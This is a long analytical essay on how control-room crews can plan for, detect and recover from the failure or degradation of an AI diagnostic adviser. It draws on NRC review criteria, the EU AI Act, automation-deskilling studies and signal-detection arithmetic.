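Another criterion, even more important for assistive systems, is that the planned sequence of actions may use only alarms, controls, displays and equipment that would be available and functional during the event. If the disturbance could also cut power to the adviser's server, the analyst has to use the 25-minute figure. A plant can use the 17-minute figure only if it can show that the adviser would keep working during the event.

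Guideline B.5.3 in the third revision of NUREG-0700, which concerns risk analysis, supports much the same conclusion. The NRC has since published a fourth revision. When a risk analysis counts on operators to recover from the loss of a digital function, the NRC wants analysts to consider which instruments the operators would also have lost and how much time they would have. Analysts should also allow for self-tests that find only the failures their designers thought of, and for systems that detect a failure but don't switch to their spare. An analysis that assumes the adviser will always signal its own failure would break that guideline.

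All of this depends on the time estimates, and applicants have to justify a figure such as 12 minutes for diagnosis by hand. Under the NRC guidance, they break the work into small parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure or starting a pump, and estimate how long each takes. They also account for communication, travel time and working conditions. They can use interviews, past events, computer models or expert panels, but the NRC warns that expert judgement is open to bias. It also notes that the time intervals in one industry standard came from tests with analogue controls and may not be accurate for these estimates. The same doubt would apply to figures from conventional control rooms if a plant used them for crews with an AI adviser.

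A separate group then checks the estimate. Finally, the crews perform the action in real time on a simulator that matches the plant, with the staffing the analysis assumed. For actions that back up a digital protection system, the scenarios should include a range of digital failures and failed displays. The crews' mean time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.

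The second condition is much harder to meet. Suppose five crews work without the adviser and take 22, 23, 25, 26 and 29 minutes. The mean is 25 minutes, as estimated, and every crew finishes under the 30-minute limit. Adding a five-minute margin to each time leaves only the two fastest crews under the limit. The plant would then have to change the design or the strategy, and the NRC suggests considering automation if no manual strategy succeeds.

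After operators pass the test, applicants should monitor whether they keep the ability, though the full simulator test need not be repeated. This may be the hardest part for a plant with a good adviser, because its operators will rarely do the 12-minute diagnosis themselves during real operation.

The guidance makes a handover to another team difficult to credit. In 2014 the NRC reported that commenters on the draft appendix had asked it to credit actions outside the main control room, and that its staff had not made the change. The 2016 version includes tests for work outside the control room, such as trying it on the actual equipment, but it still expects control-room staff to carry out the procedure steps that direct a credited action.

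These review criteria cover nuclear safety functions, and a chemical plant or a hospital has no duty to follow them. But the arithmetic applies to any task with a deadline, and a plant can do a first version on one sheet of paper.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The deployer would typically assign human oversight to control-room operators.

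The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, comes closest to defining a role for operators. Providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. All of these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a provider must do is open to argument.

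Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe what the system can and can't do, the known circumstances that may reduce its accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in those instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The crew using the diagnostic adviser would then have a figure, such as 94 per cent, to compare with their own records.

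According to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and support them, monitor the system, and suspend its use in case of risk.

An operator under these rules may therefore set the adviser aside, and the company must sometimes do so. The articles give much less detail on how the operator then does the job. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one option among several. None of the four articles requires anyone to show that a person could finish the task in time without the system. A provider could comply with Article 14 by building a good off switch, even though the crew that used it would still need the 25 minutes.

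According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The duties for Annex III uses, which include critical infrastructure according to the National Law Review, were originally to begin on 2 August 2026. The amended *Article 113* also applies the December 2027 date to Articles 13 to 15.

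These duties may not apply to many advisers. The Annex III entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in a few sectors, such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and a chemical plant is not obviously among them. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely to assist users or optimise performance do not count.

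A vendor could describe the diagnostic adviser as a tool to help operators find faults faster, which makes it look like user assistance, or as a way to prevent dangerous pressure rises, which makes it look like a safety component. If the adviser failed, the crew would lose the same help under either description, so a plant should not base its planning for failure on the legal label.

### What agencies advise or propose

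The multi-agency guidance led by CISA is voluntary, but it is more concrete than the Act about failure. Its fourth principle holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property. CISA and its partners ask companies to make sure AI systems can fail without disrupting critical operations, and to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI systems. This advice works only if those systems are still in place and someone can still use them, and the same document lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of depending on AI.

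In the United States, the NRC has begun to look for places where its rules assume that a human does the work. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports on a Southwest Research Institute study that found potential gaps in 71 of the agency's regulatory guides and sorted them into eight categories. One category is "implied manual actions", which Dennis does not define but which presumably covers guides that assume a person will do something that AI might now do. If so, there may be no document that specifies who takes the action back when the AI fails. The study also concluded that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps. The NRC's working group prefers new guidance to new rules, and as of September 2025 it had only recommended ways to develop that guidance.

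The AI Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a notice of proposed amendment on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which is a non-binding draft for public comment. It builds on EASA's 2024 concept paper, which includes objectives for failure management. Under these objectives, designers should make the AI system able to diagnose a failure, give the user the relevant information, propose a solution and help the user carry it out.

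This would give the operator a better-informed role than the right to switch the system off. But it relies on the impaired system, or part of it, to report its own impairment. That could work when a data feed drops out, but not for silent failures such as model drift.

### Responsibility without means

All of these texts make a person responsible when the machine fails, but Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this person often can't do what the role demands. In her account, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. But operators who seldom control the process by hand lose the skill, and they lack an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come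 in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the adviser example, half an hour is all the time available.

She also questioned the checking role. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it can hardly expect a person to judge whether those decisions are right. This objection seems too strong for the diagnostic adviser, because checking one suggested cause against the readings is usually easier than finding the cause among dozens. The objection is stronger where the system uses patterns that no operator could verify from the displays.

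Bainbridge was writing about automatic control. Operators who get advice from an AI system still run the plant themselves, so they should know its state better than people who only monitor automation. They lose practice mainly in diagnosis. Morrow and Hughes Green expect the problem Bainbridge described to grow in advanced reactors, where operators will seldom perform critical actions by hand and long quiet periods may end in a sudden peak in workload.

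In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argues that when a complex automated system has an accident, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, show that this can happen, but not how often. The right to override could be used to shift blame in this way. After an accident, a company could point out that the operator was free to disregard the adviser's ranking, without mentioning that checking it would have taken longer than the crew had.

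The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case of a safety analysis that relied on people without adequately testing whether they could respond. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the airflow triggered MCAS, a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted on the aircraft directly rather than advising the pilots, but the case is relevant here because of the role the safety analysis gave them.

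Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond immediately and correctly, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement and also set off other warnings. The crews in the two crashes faced several alerts at once, including a shaking control column and disagreeing speed and altitude readings, and did not react as Boeing had assumed. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, the system that moved the stabiliser.

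Boeing's figure for how long pilots take to detect and diagnose the fault came from a test without the confusion that the fault creates. A plant would make the same mistake if it timed its crews with the adviser switched off and then relied on the result for an adviser that was giving wrong rankings. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts a failure can produce affect pilots' ability to recognise and respond to it, and that the Federal Aviation Administration develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses.

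The usual reply to Bainbridge and Elish is that the role works if operators get enough time, good information and regular practice. The NRC's criteria are a detailed version of this reply, since they require evidence of all three before anyone may count on the operator. The simulator crews who switched back to paper procedures give the reply some support, although they were still used to paper. The reply is reasonable, but it holds only as long as the company keeps meeting these conditions. A plant that cuts a control-room position after installing an adviser may lose the third person the backup needs. If it drops the practice sessions a few years later, the diagnosis that took 12 minutes may take 20 minutes.

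A company that can't meet the conditions could give its operators a smaller role. Morrow and Hughes Green compare reactor designs in which operators can do little more than shut the plant down with highly autonomous designs in which operators may still have to step in under unforeseen conditions. They note that the human-factors problems differ markedly between the two. In the process plant, a crew that can't reliably diagnose a fault by hand within 30 minutes may well be able to cut the feed within five. Management would then have to give the shift supervisor standing permission to cut the feed and accept the lost production each time, even when the adviser turns out to have been right.

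## How well people perform once the aid is gone

The time budget for the process plant assumed that operators could diagnose a fault in 12 minutes with the adviser off. That figure is an estimate of their unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task without the assistive system. Operators who know that the system has failed may still perform badly without it. The NRC cites a 2007 study of pilots and failed instruments by Brou and colleagues to make the point that detecting a degraded condition is not necessarily enough to manage it.

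### Why performance drops

Operators who lose an aid may not know the state of the process well enough to take over. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness, which consists of noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. People who rely on a system check fewer readings themselves. According to the NRC, their monitoring suffers most when the system has been reliable and they are busy with other tasks. Gaps in their knowledge build up over minutes or hours of normal operation, and operators notice them within seconds of losing the aid. They then have to work out what the process is doing while they take over the system's task.

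When the automation in a partly automated car stops, drivers can need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road ahead as they normally would. A control-room crew has far more to catch up on. The crew still runs the plant itself, but if it has got used to reading the adviser's top-ranked cause, it may not have looked at the trends behind that cause.

Workload also jumps within seconds or minutes and stays high for as long as the aid is missing. For example, when the simulator crews lost their computer-based emergency procedures, they had to retrieve data and assess its quality, work through the logic of each step, keep their place in the procedure and track which earlier instructions still applied. The software had been doing these tasks, so the shift supervisor could concentrate on planning and diagnosis.

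Skills fade over months or years without practice, and less expert people may lose mental skills more easily. An operator who trained with the aid from the start may never have learned to work without it. Both problems exist before the aid fails, and its failure reveals them.

The effects can add up. With more invented figures, the 30-minute example from the process plant could go like this:

| What happens | Added minutes | Time required |
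|---|---|---|
| The crew knows from the start that the adviser is off | 0 | 25 |
| The adviser instead stops two minutes into the diagnosis | 2 | 27 |
| The crew catches up on trends it had not followed | 3 | 30 |
| Diagnosis by hand takes 20 minutes, not 12, for lack of practice | 8 | 38 |

The 25 minutes already include the extra work, if enough people are on shift. An early warning that the adviser is off would remove the two-minute delay and probably most of the catching up. It would not help with the last eight minutes, because operators cannot relearn diagnosis during an alarm burst.

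### Degrees of automation

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the system works and worsens it when the system fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the observation that taller trees fall harder.

Their main evidence is their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems within each experiment by how much each did for the user. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given job or went on to a later stage of the task. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that only flags abnormal symptoms would rank below one that also diagnoses the patient, which would rank below one that also recommends a treatment.

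Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers could not average them. Instead, they ranked the amount of automation and the results, counting only statistically significant differences in the results. They then used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. A negative value means that scores fell as automation increased.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Mean correlation with degree of automation |
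|---|---|---|
| Performance while the system worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as users rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The result on breakdowns, which matters most here, is statistically significant, but only five of the nine experiments showed the decline. The correlation also shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. If users of the more automated system were always slower after a breakdown, the correlation would be the same whether they lost ten seconds or ten minutes. A plant therefore cannot use the −0.34 to adjust its 12-minute estimate.

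The researchers also looked separately at six experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the system worked and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of the situation when they choose their own actions and lose that awareness when a system chooses for them. This explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, whose correlations were −0.82 and −1.

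The diagnostic adviser is near that boundary because it ranks causes, which is analysis, but also links to a procedure, which is almost choosing an action. If the researchers are right, a crew that habitually follows the link will have more trouble without the adviser than a crew that reads the ranking and picks the procedure itself.

In one of the 18 experiments, Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation (General Aviation News, 2009). One group had colour-coded altitudes, and another had a system that highlighted possible collisions. When the systems failed, people who had worked with more automation were worse at detecting collisions than those who had worked with less.

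Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and three used experts. The researchers found no sign that the type of participant changed the pattern, but they were unlikely to detect a difference with only three experiments on experts.

### Professional operators in a realistic simulator

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning question whether the existing data are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces such as real control rooms. To supply better data, they tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks on a full-scope nuclear simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

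The operators used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system. They worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. In the failure scenario, a relief valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and they scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

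Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. A working aid may well help a crew manage a broken valve, and a better aid may help more. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to switch the procedure system off or make it suggest wrong steps.

This objection seems decisive for anyone planning for the loss of an aid. The experiment shows that professionals can still deal with a plant fault while using a highly automated procedure system, but not what they do when that system stops. A plant should therefore not cite it as evidence that its crews would cope without the system.

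The other objections are weaker but could also explain part of the difference:

- The test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings did follow the predicted pattern, with more problems of being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to measured performance, which showed no such effect.
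- The study included no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal work with losses after a failure.
- There were eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, which may be too few to reveal a real difference.

Small studies can easily miss a real difference between how crews perform with an aid and without it. Suppose researchers time eight crews with an aid and again without it, and the true difference is half a standard deviation. They would get a statistically significant result only about 23 per cent of the time. They would need 34 crews to raise that to 80 per cent, and few simulators are ever used by that many.

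Professional operators may also be less affected by the loss of an aid, but this experiment can't confirm that. They know their plant, have many other displays to consult and have dealt with failed equipment before. Wickens and colleagues accept that the pool of evidence lacked real operators in complex settings, and they say it is an open question whether the effect extends to such settings.

The study of crews who lost their computer-based procedures comes closer to the missing test, because the crews were professionals and the aid itself failed. But the researchers only observed and interviewed them, and did not compare them with crews who had used a simpler aid or none.

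### Air traffic control and driving

*Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) reports an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which 16 certified controllers handled simulated traffic. They used one of three sets of tools: paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or software that predicted conflicts and let controllers try out a solution. Controllers worked as the radar controller or as the data controller, who assists the radar controller.

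Overall, more automation lowered the controllers' situation awareness and raised their workload. The detailed results were less consistent, and in one comparison awareness was lowest with the middle set of tools. With more automation, data controllers spent more time looking at the tool and less at the radar display. Where the expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated controllers higher with more automation.

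Willems and Heiney's experiment shows that experienced people can lose track of a situation while their aid is working and their performance looks good. A supervisor who judged the controllers by their results would have had no reason to worry. The controllers' workload also rose, whereas automation tended to reduce workload in the 18 pooled experiments. Willems and Heiney varied the tools but did not make them fail, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about recovery.

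Vu and colleagues (2012) studied how relying on automated tools while learning air traffic management affects students' skills when the tools fail. The NRC cites their finding that training in manual operations significantly improved recovery. This fits the idea that some people struggle without an aid because they never learned to work without it, and it makes manual practice an obvious remedy.

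The driving studies concern systems that steer or control speed rather than advise the driver. According to the NRC, Shen and Neyens (2014) found that drivers had more difficulty recovering from a failure with high levels of automation than with low ones. The review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* covers 59 studies published since 2017 and reports that drivers have lower attention and situation awareness when they use systems that control both steering and acceleration than when they drive manually.

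Drivers' reactions also depend on what else they can see. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), participants responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often did not react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. Operators may likewise miss the loss of an adviser on a quiet shift, when no alarms draw their attention to it.

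Early warning can greatly improve how well people take over. Test-track research suggests that drivers can take over safely if the car prompts them before the hazard comes into view. They then drive about as well as after a long stretch of manual driving, at least when the automation has been on for less than 15 minutes. This is encouraging for losses that come with early warning, but it probably applies poorly to diagnosis, because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while a crew may have to reconstruct half an hour of plant behaviour.

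### What students can tell us about professionals

Most of the findings on failed sensors come from students doing simplified tasks, and the NRC says many of the studies behind its conclusions on automation and time delays have the same weakness. Its topics for future research include whether the sensor findings hold for professional operators in real control rooms.

Using students as participants could bias the results in either direction. The students were still learning to monitor and control the simulated process when the fault occurred, so they had little experience to rely on. The performance of an operator with ten years' experience should drop less when an aid disappears, so in this respect the experiments probably exaggerate the problem.

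An experiment that lasts a few hours cannot show skill fading over years. Participants may also expect the aid to fail, since such experiments are often run to study failure. A professional who has used a reliable aid every day for five years has had time to lose skill and has little reason to expect a failure on any given day. In these respects, the experiments probably understate how much performance suffers when the aid is gone.

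The simplified tasks could make the drop in performance look larger or smaller than it would be in a real control room, where operators have more independent readings to check but also far more information to catch up on. The experiments give good reason to expect some drop after the aid is lost, especially if the loss is unexpected, but they aren't enough to determine how many minutes a plant should allow.

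### Evidence from AI systems

The best-known evidence on professionals who use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025).

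After the AI was introduced, doctors used it in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
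| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the AI caused the drop, long experience did not prevent it.

Whether the AI caused this is much less certain. The study was observational, and the patients before and after were different people. Examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and outside experts suggested when the paper appeared that a heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had without it a few months earlier (last row of the table). This suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, perhaps the mix of patients or the pace of work.

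Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to searching less carefully because they expected the software to point things out. That habit might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill, but the detection rates don't show which happened. A stronger study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres and compare unaided examinations there with those at centres still waiting for it.

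The colonoscopy results also don't show the effects of a sudden failure, because the doctors worked without AI on scheduled days and didn't lose it in the middle of an examination. A crew whose adviser stops during an alarm burst would have to deal with the surprise and the extra work as well.

Two experiments have measured how well people perform after losing help from a language model. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without an AI assistant. Students with an ordinary chat assistant scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without one. In a later exam without the assistant, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. Another group, whose assistant gave hints prepared with teachers, did even better in practice and showed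 little or no loss in the exam.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. About half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others averaged 67 per cent.

Both experiments tested people who were learning something new, so they are relevant to an operator who joins the plant after the adviser is installed and learns diagnosis with its help. They provide little evidence about a veteran who diagnosed faults by hand for years before it arrived. The result with the hints suggests that the design of an aid affects how much its users learn. An adviser that showed the readings behind its ranking might therefore prepare a new operator better than one that showed only the answer, though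 neither experiment involved running a plant.

Control-room research on AI has mostly examined whether the aid helps while it works, rather than how people perform once it is gone. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulated formaldehyde plant that closely resembles the process plant in the running example. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were split into four groups of 23. The first group had no special support, the second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI decision support system.

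The participants handled three scenarios. In one, a tank's automatic pressure control failed and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, they faced a flood of alarms and had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating.

As in the nuclear simulator study, the plant failed and the aid kept working. The group with on-screen procedures but no AI shows how people perform when they have never had the AI. People who have had it and then lost it may do better or worse. Researchers could test this by adding a fifth group that practises with the AI and loses it when the alarms begin. If that group did worse than the group that never had the AI, the difference would show how much of the drop in performance comes from having relied on it. The same comparison with professional operators who had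 used the aid for a year or more would also begin to show how much skill they had lost.

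## Deciding whether to keep using a degraded system

The worse a crew performs without its aid, the more it stands to lose by switching the aid off. Suppose the crew at the process plant learns, during an alarm burst, that a level sensor has drifted and that the diagnostic adviser uses that sensor. The adviser still produces rankings, and many of them may be right. The crew must decide how much to rely on them.

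### Five ways to use it

The crew has more choices than on and off, and each one requires different knowledge.

| Choice | What the crew does with the adviser | What operators must know |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Follows the rankings as before | That the fault does not affect the present task |
| Some functions only | Uses it to find procedures but ignores the ranking | Which functions depend on the faulty part |
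| Use with independent verification | Compares each ranking with other evidence before acting | Roughly how accurate the adviser still is, which evidence is independent of it, and whether there is time to check |
| Display kept but not acted on | Leaves the rankings on a screen for technicians to study | That they can do the task by hand and disregard what they see |
| Switched off | Works from the alarm list, trends and paper procedures | That the backup works and that they can finish in time with it |

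Using only some functions of a degraded system is hard when it relies on a machine-learning model. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which outputs use a given sensor, but in a trained model every input may influence every position in the ranking. Engineers could replay recorded alarm bursts with the level signal altered and note which rankings change. If nobody has done this before the sensor drifts, the crew has no good basis for trusting one part of the ranking over another.

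An operator who verifies only the top-ranked cause may never consider a cause that the adviser left out. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) distinguishes errors in which people follow wrong advice from errors in which they fail to act because the system gave no prompt. Stein also warns that people search less widely for other explanations once a system has suggested one. A proper check of a degraded adviser therefore includes looking for causes missing from its list.

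An AI system with several components can also lose them one at a time. *Degradation and Recovery*, a set of design notes for nuclear control rooms, proposes four reduced states for an AI made up of several cooperating agents, each state with its own display. In the mildest, some agents are offline but the core function remains. In another, all the agents run on the same underlying model, so they may agree because they share its errors. The other two are a single agent working alone and no AI at all. The scheme is not an industry standard, but it has a practical advantage over a general "degraded" label, because operators who know that the agents share a model can give less weight to their agreement.

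### The arithmetic of combining two judgements

Whether a degraded aid is worth using depends on how good it still is, how good the operator is, and how much weight the operator gives it. Signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well someone distinguishes two situations, can be used to calculate their combined effect.

Take the question of whether a heat exchanger is leaking. The hit rate is the share of real leaks that the operator recognises, and the false alarm rate is the share of other cases in which the operator wrongly reports a leak. Sensitivity combines the two:

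sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A sensitivity of 0 means performance is no better than guessing. An operator with a hit rate of 77 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 23 per cent has a sensitivity of about 1.5, and an adviser with a hit rate of 89 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent has a sensitivity of about 2.5.

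Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a model in which the operator and the aid each estimate the strength of the evidence and the operator takes a weighted average. Let h be the operator's sensitivity, a the adviser's, and u and v the weights on their estimates. A leak shifts the weighted sum by uh + va. The random errors in the two estimates partly cancel, so their combined spread is only √(u² + v²). Dividing the shift by the spread gives the sensitivity of the two together:

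joint sensitivity = (uh + va) ÷ √(u² + v²)

The best weights are proportional to h and a, so the better judge gets more weight. With those weights, the formula reduces to √(h² + a²). For h = 1.5 and a = 2.5, the result is 2.92, which is better than either judge alone.

Now suppose the sensor drifts and the adviser's sensitivity falls to 0.5. If the operator doesn't know this and keeps the old weights, the joint sensitivity is:

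(1.5 × 1.5 + 2.5 × 0.5) ÷ √(1.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 ÷ 2.92 = 1.20

The operator would have done better alone. If the weights were adjusted to the adviser's new sensitivity, the result would be 1.58. The last column below gives the share of correct answers if leaks are present in half of the cases and neither judge is biased towards either answer.

| Situation | Weights, operator : adviser | Sensitivity | Correct |
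|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | none | 1.50 | 77% |
| Healthy adviser | 1.5 : 2.5 | 2.92 | 93% |
| Degraded adviser, old weights | 1.5 : 2.5 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Degraded adviser, adjusted weights | 1.5 : 0.5 | 1.58 | 79% |

An operator who adjusts perfectly gains less than two percentage points by keeping this badly degraded adviser, while one who doesn't adjust loses almost five. Switching it off therefore gives up at most a small gain and avoids the larger loss.

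If the fault is milder, the crew is better off leaving the adviser on. When the adviser's sensitivity drops only to 1.5, an operator using the old weights still reaches a sensitivity of 2.06, or about 85 per cent correct. Switching the adviser off would reduce that to 77 per cent. With the old weights, the adviser does harm only when its sensitivity is below about 0.85, which corresponds to 66 per cent correct. The crew therefore needs to know whether the adviser is above or below that threshold, but not its exact accuracy.

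### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The formula assumes that the operator and the adviser make independent errors. In a control room, their errors are often correlated because both rely on the same sensors. If the correlation is r, the spread becomes √(u² + v² + 2ruv). With a correlation of 0.5 and the old weights, the healthy adviser and the operator together reach 2.43, slightly worse than the adviser alone. With the degraded adviser, they reach 1.00 instead of 1.20. An operator who checks a ranking against the same drifting sensor the adviser used becomes more confident without becoming much more accurate.

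Another assumption is that the evidence varies by the same amount whether or not there is a leak. A single sensitivity figure also doesn't show differences between types of fault. A drifting level sensor might leave the adviser as good as ever at finding electrical faults but useless at finding leaks. Its average sensitivity would then be too low for electrical faults and too high for leaks. The crew would do better to stop using it for leaks and keep using it for electrical faults, provided the engineers have established which faults the drift affects.

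The model also needs a yes-or-no question and two graded estimates, but the adviser chooses among many causes. If it shows only their order, the operator can't tell whether the top cause is narrowly or clearly ahead. Most importantly, somebody has to know how accurate the adviser is now, and establishing that from confirmed cases can take months.

### How people weigh an aid's advice

Bartlett and McCarley compared this ideal with what people do. In three experiments, adults decided whether images of random orange and blue dots contained more orange or more blue. The split averaged 52 to 48 per cent. In some trials, they had an automated aid that was right 93 per cent of the time.

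The aid raised people's sensitivity by 0.54 on average, but the best weighting of their own judgment and the aid's would have raised it by about 1.00 more. Even leaving every decision to whichever was more accurate, the person or the aid, would have beaten their actual sensitivity by 0.29. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but this made no measurable difference. Neither did awarding points for correct answers in the last experiment.

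According to Bartlett and McCarley, the most plausible explanation is that people adjust their judgement towards the aid's answer, but not by enough. The right adjustment depends on the aid's accuracy. Suppose leaks are present in half of the cases and the aid is right 94 per cent of the time. When it reports a leak, the operator should overrule it only if the other evidence favours "no leak" by more than 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1. This threshold falls to 4 to 1 at 80 per cent accuracy and 1.5 to 1 at 60 per cent. An operator who always uses a threshold of 4 to 1 will therefore overrule the aid too often when it is working normally and too seldom when it is badly degraded.

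*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports similarly poor use of an aid with a sensitivity of 3. People using it combined their information much less efficiently than pairs of people working together. That seems to favour asking a colleague for a second opinion, but Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities the automation had failed to flag. The two results are compatible if colleagues help mainly when they judge separately. In the process plant, one operator could diagnose the fault without looking at the ranking, and the crew could then compare the diagnosis with the ranking.

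Judging dot images is very different from handling a burst of alarms. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had about 45 minutes with the task and lost at most a few points for a mistake. Experienced operators may know better when to overrule their aid, but the experiments give no reason to expect that people will find the best weights by themselves, even with feedback after every answer.

### The 0.70 threshold

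Designers sometimes want a single accuracy figure below which operators should stop using an aid. The usual candidate is a reliability of about 0.70. Wickens and Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments in 2007 and found that aids that were right less than about 70 per cent of the time tended to leave people worse off than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold at around 0.75, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.35.

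The worked example gave a similar figure, 66 per cent, but that figure depends on one operator's skill and one set of weights. An operator who always follows the adviser breaks even when the adviser is as accurate as the operator working alone, which is 77 per cent in the example. An operator who adjusts the weights perfectly never does worse with the aid than without it, because even a weak aid helps if it is better than guessing. The threshold therefore depends on how people use aids as much as on the aids themselves.

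How useful a given accuracy is also depends on the task. On a yes-or-no question, an aid that guesses is right half the time, so 70 per cent isn't far above chance. If the adviser has to pick one cause out of ten equally likely ones, guessing is right only 10 per cent of the time. An adviser that names the right cause 60 per cent of the time might be a great help to a crew that manages 40 per cent on its own. When the event is rare, an aid can be highly accurate and still have no value. If only one shift in a hundred has a leak, a detector that never reports one is right 99 per cent of the time.

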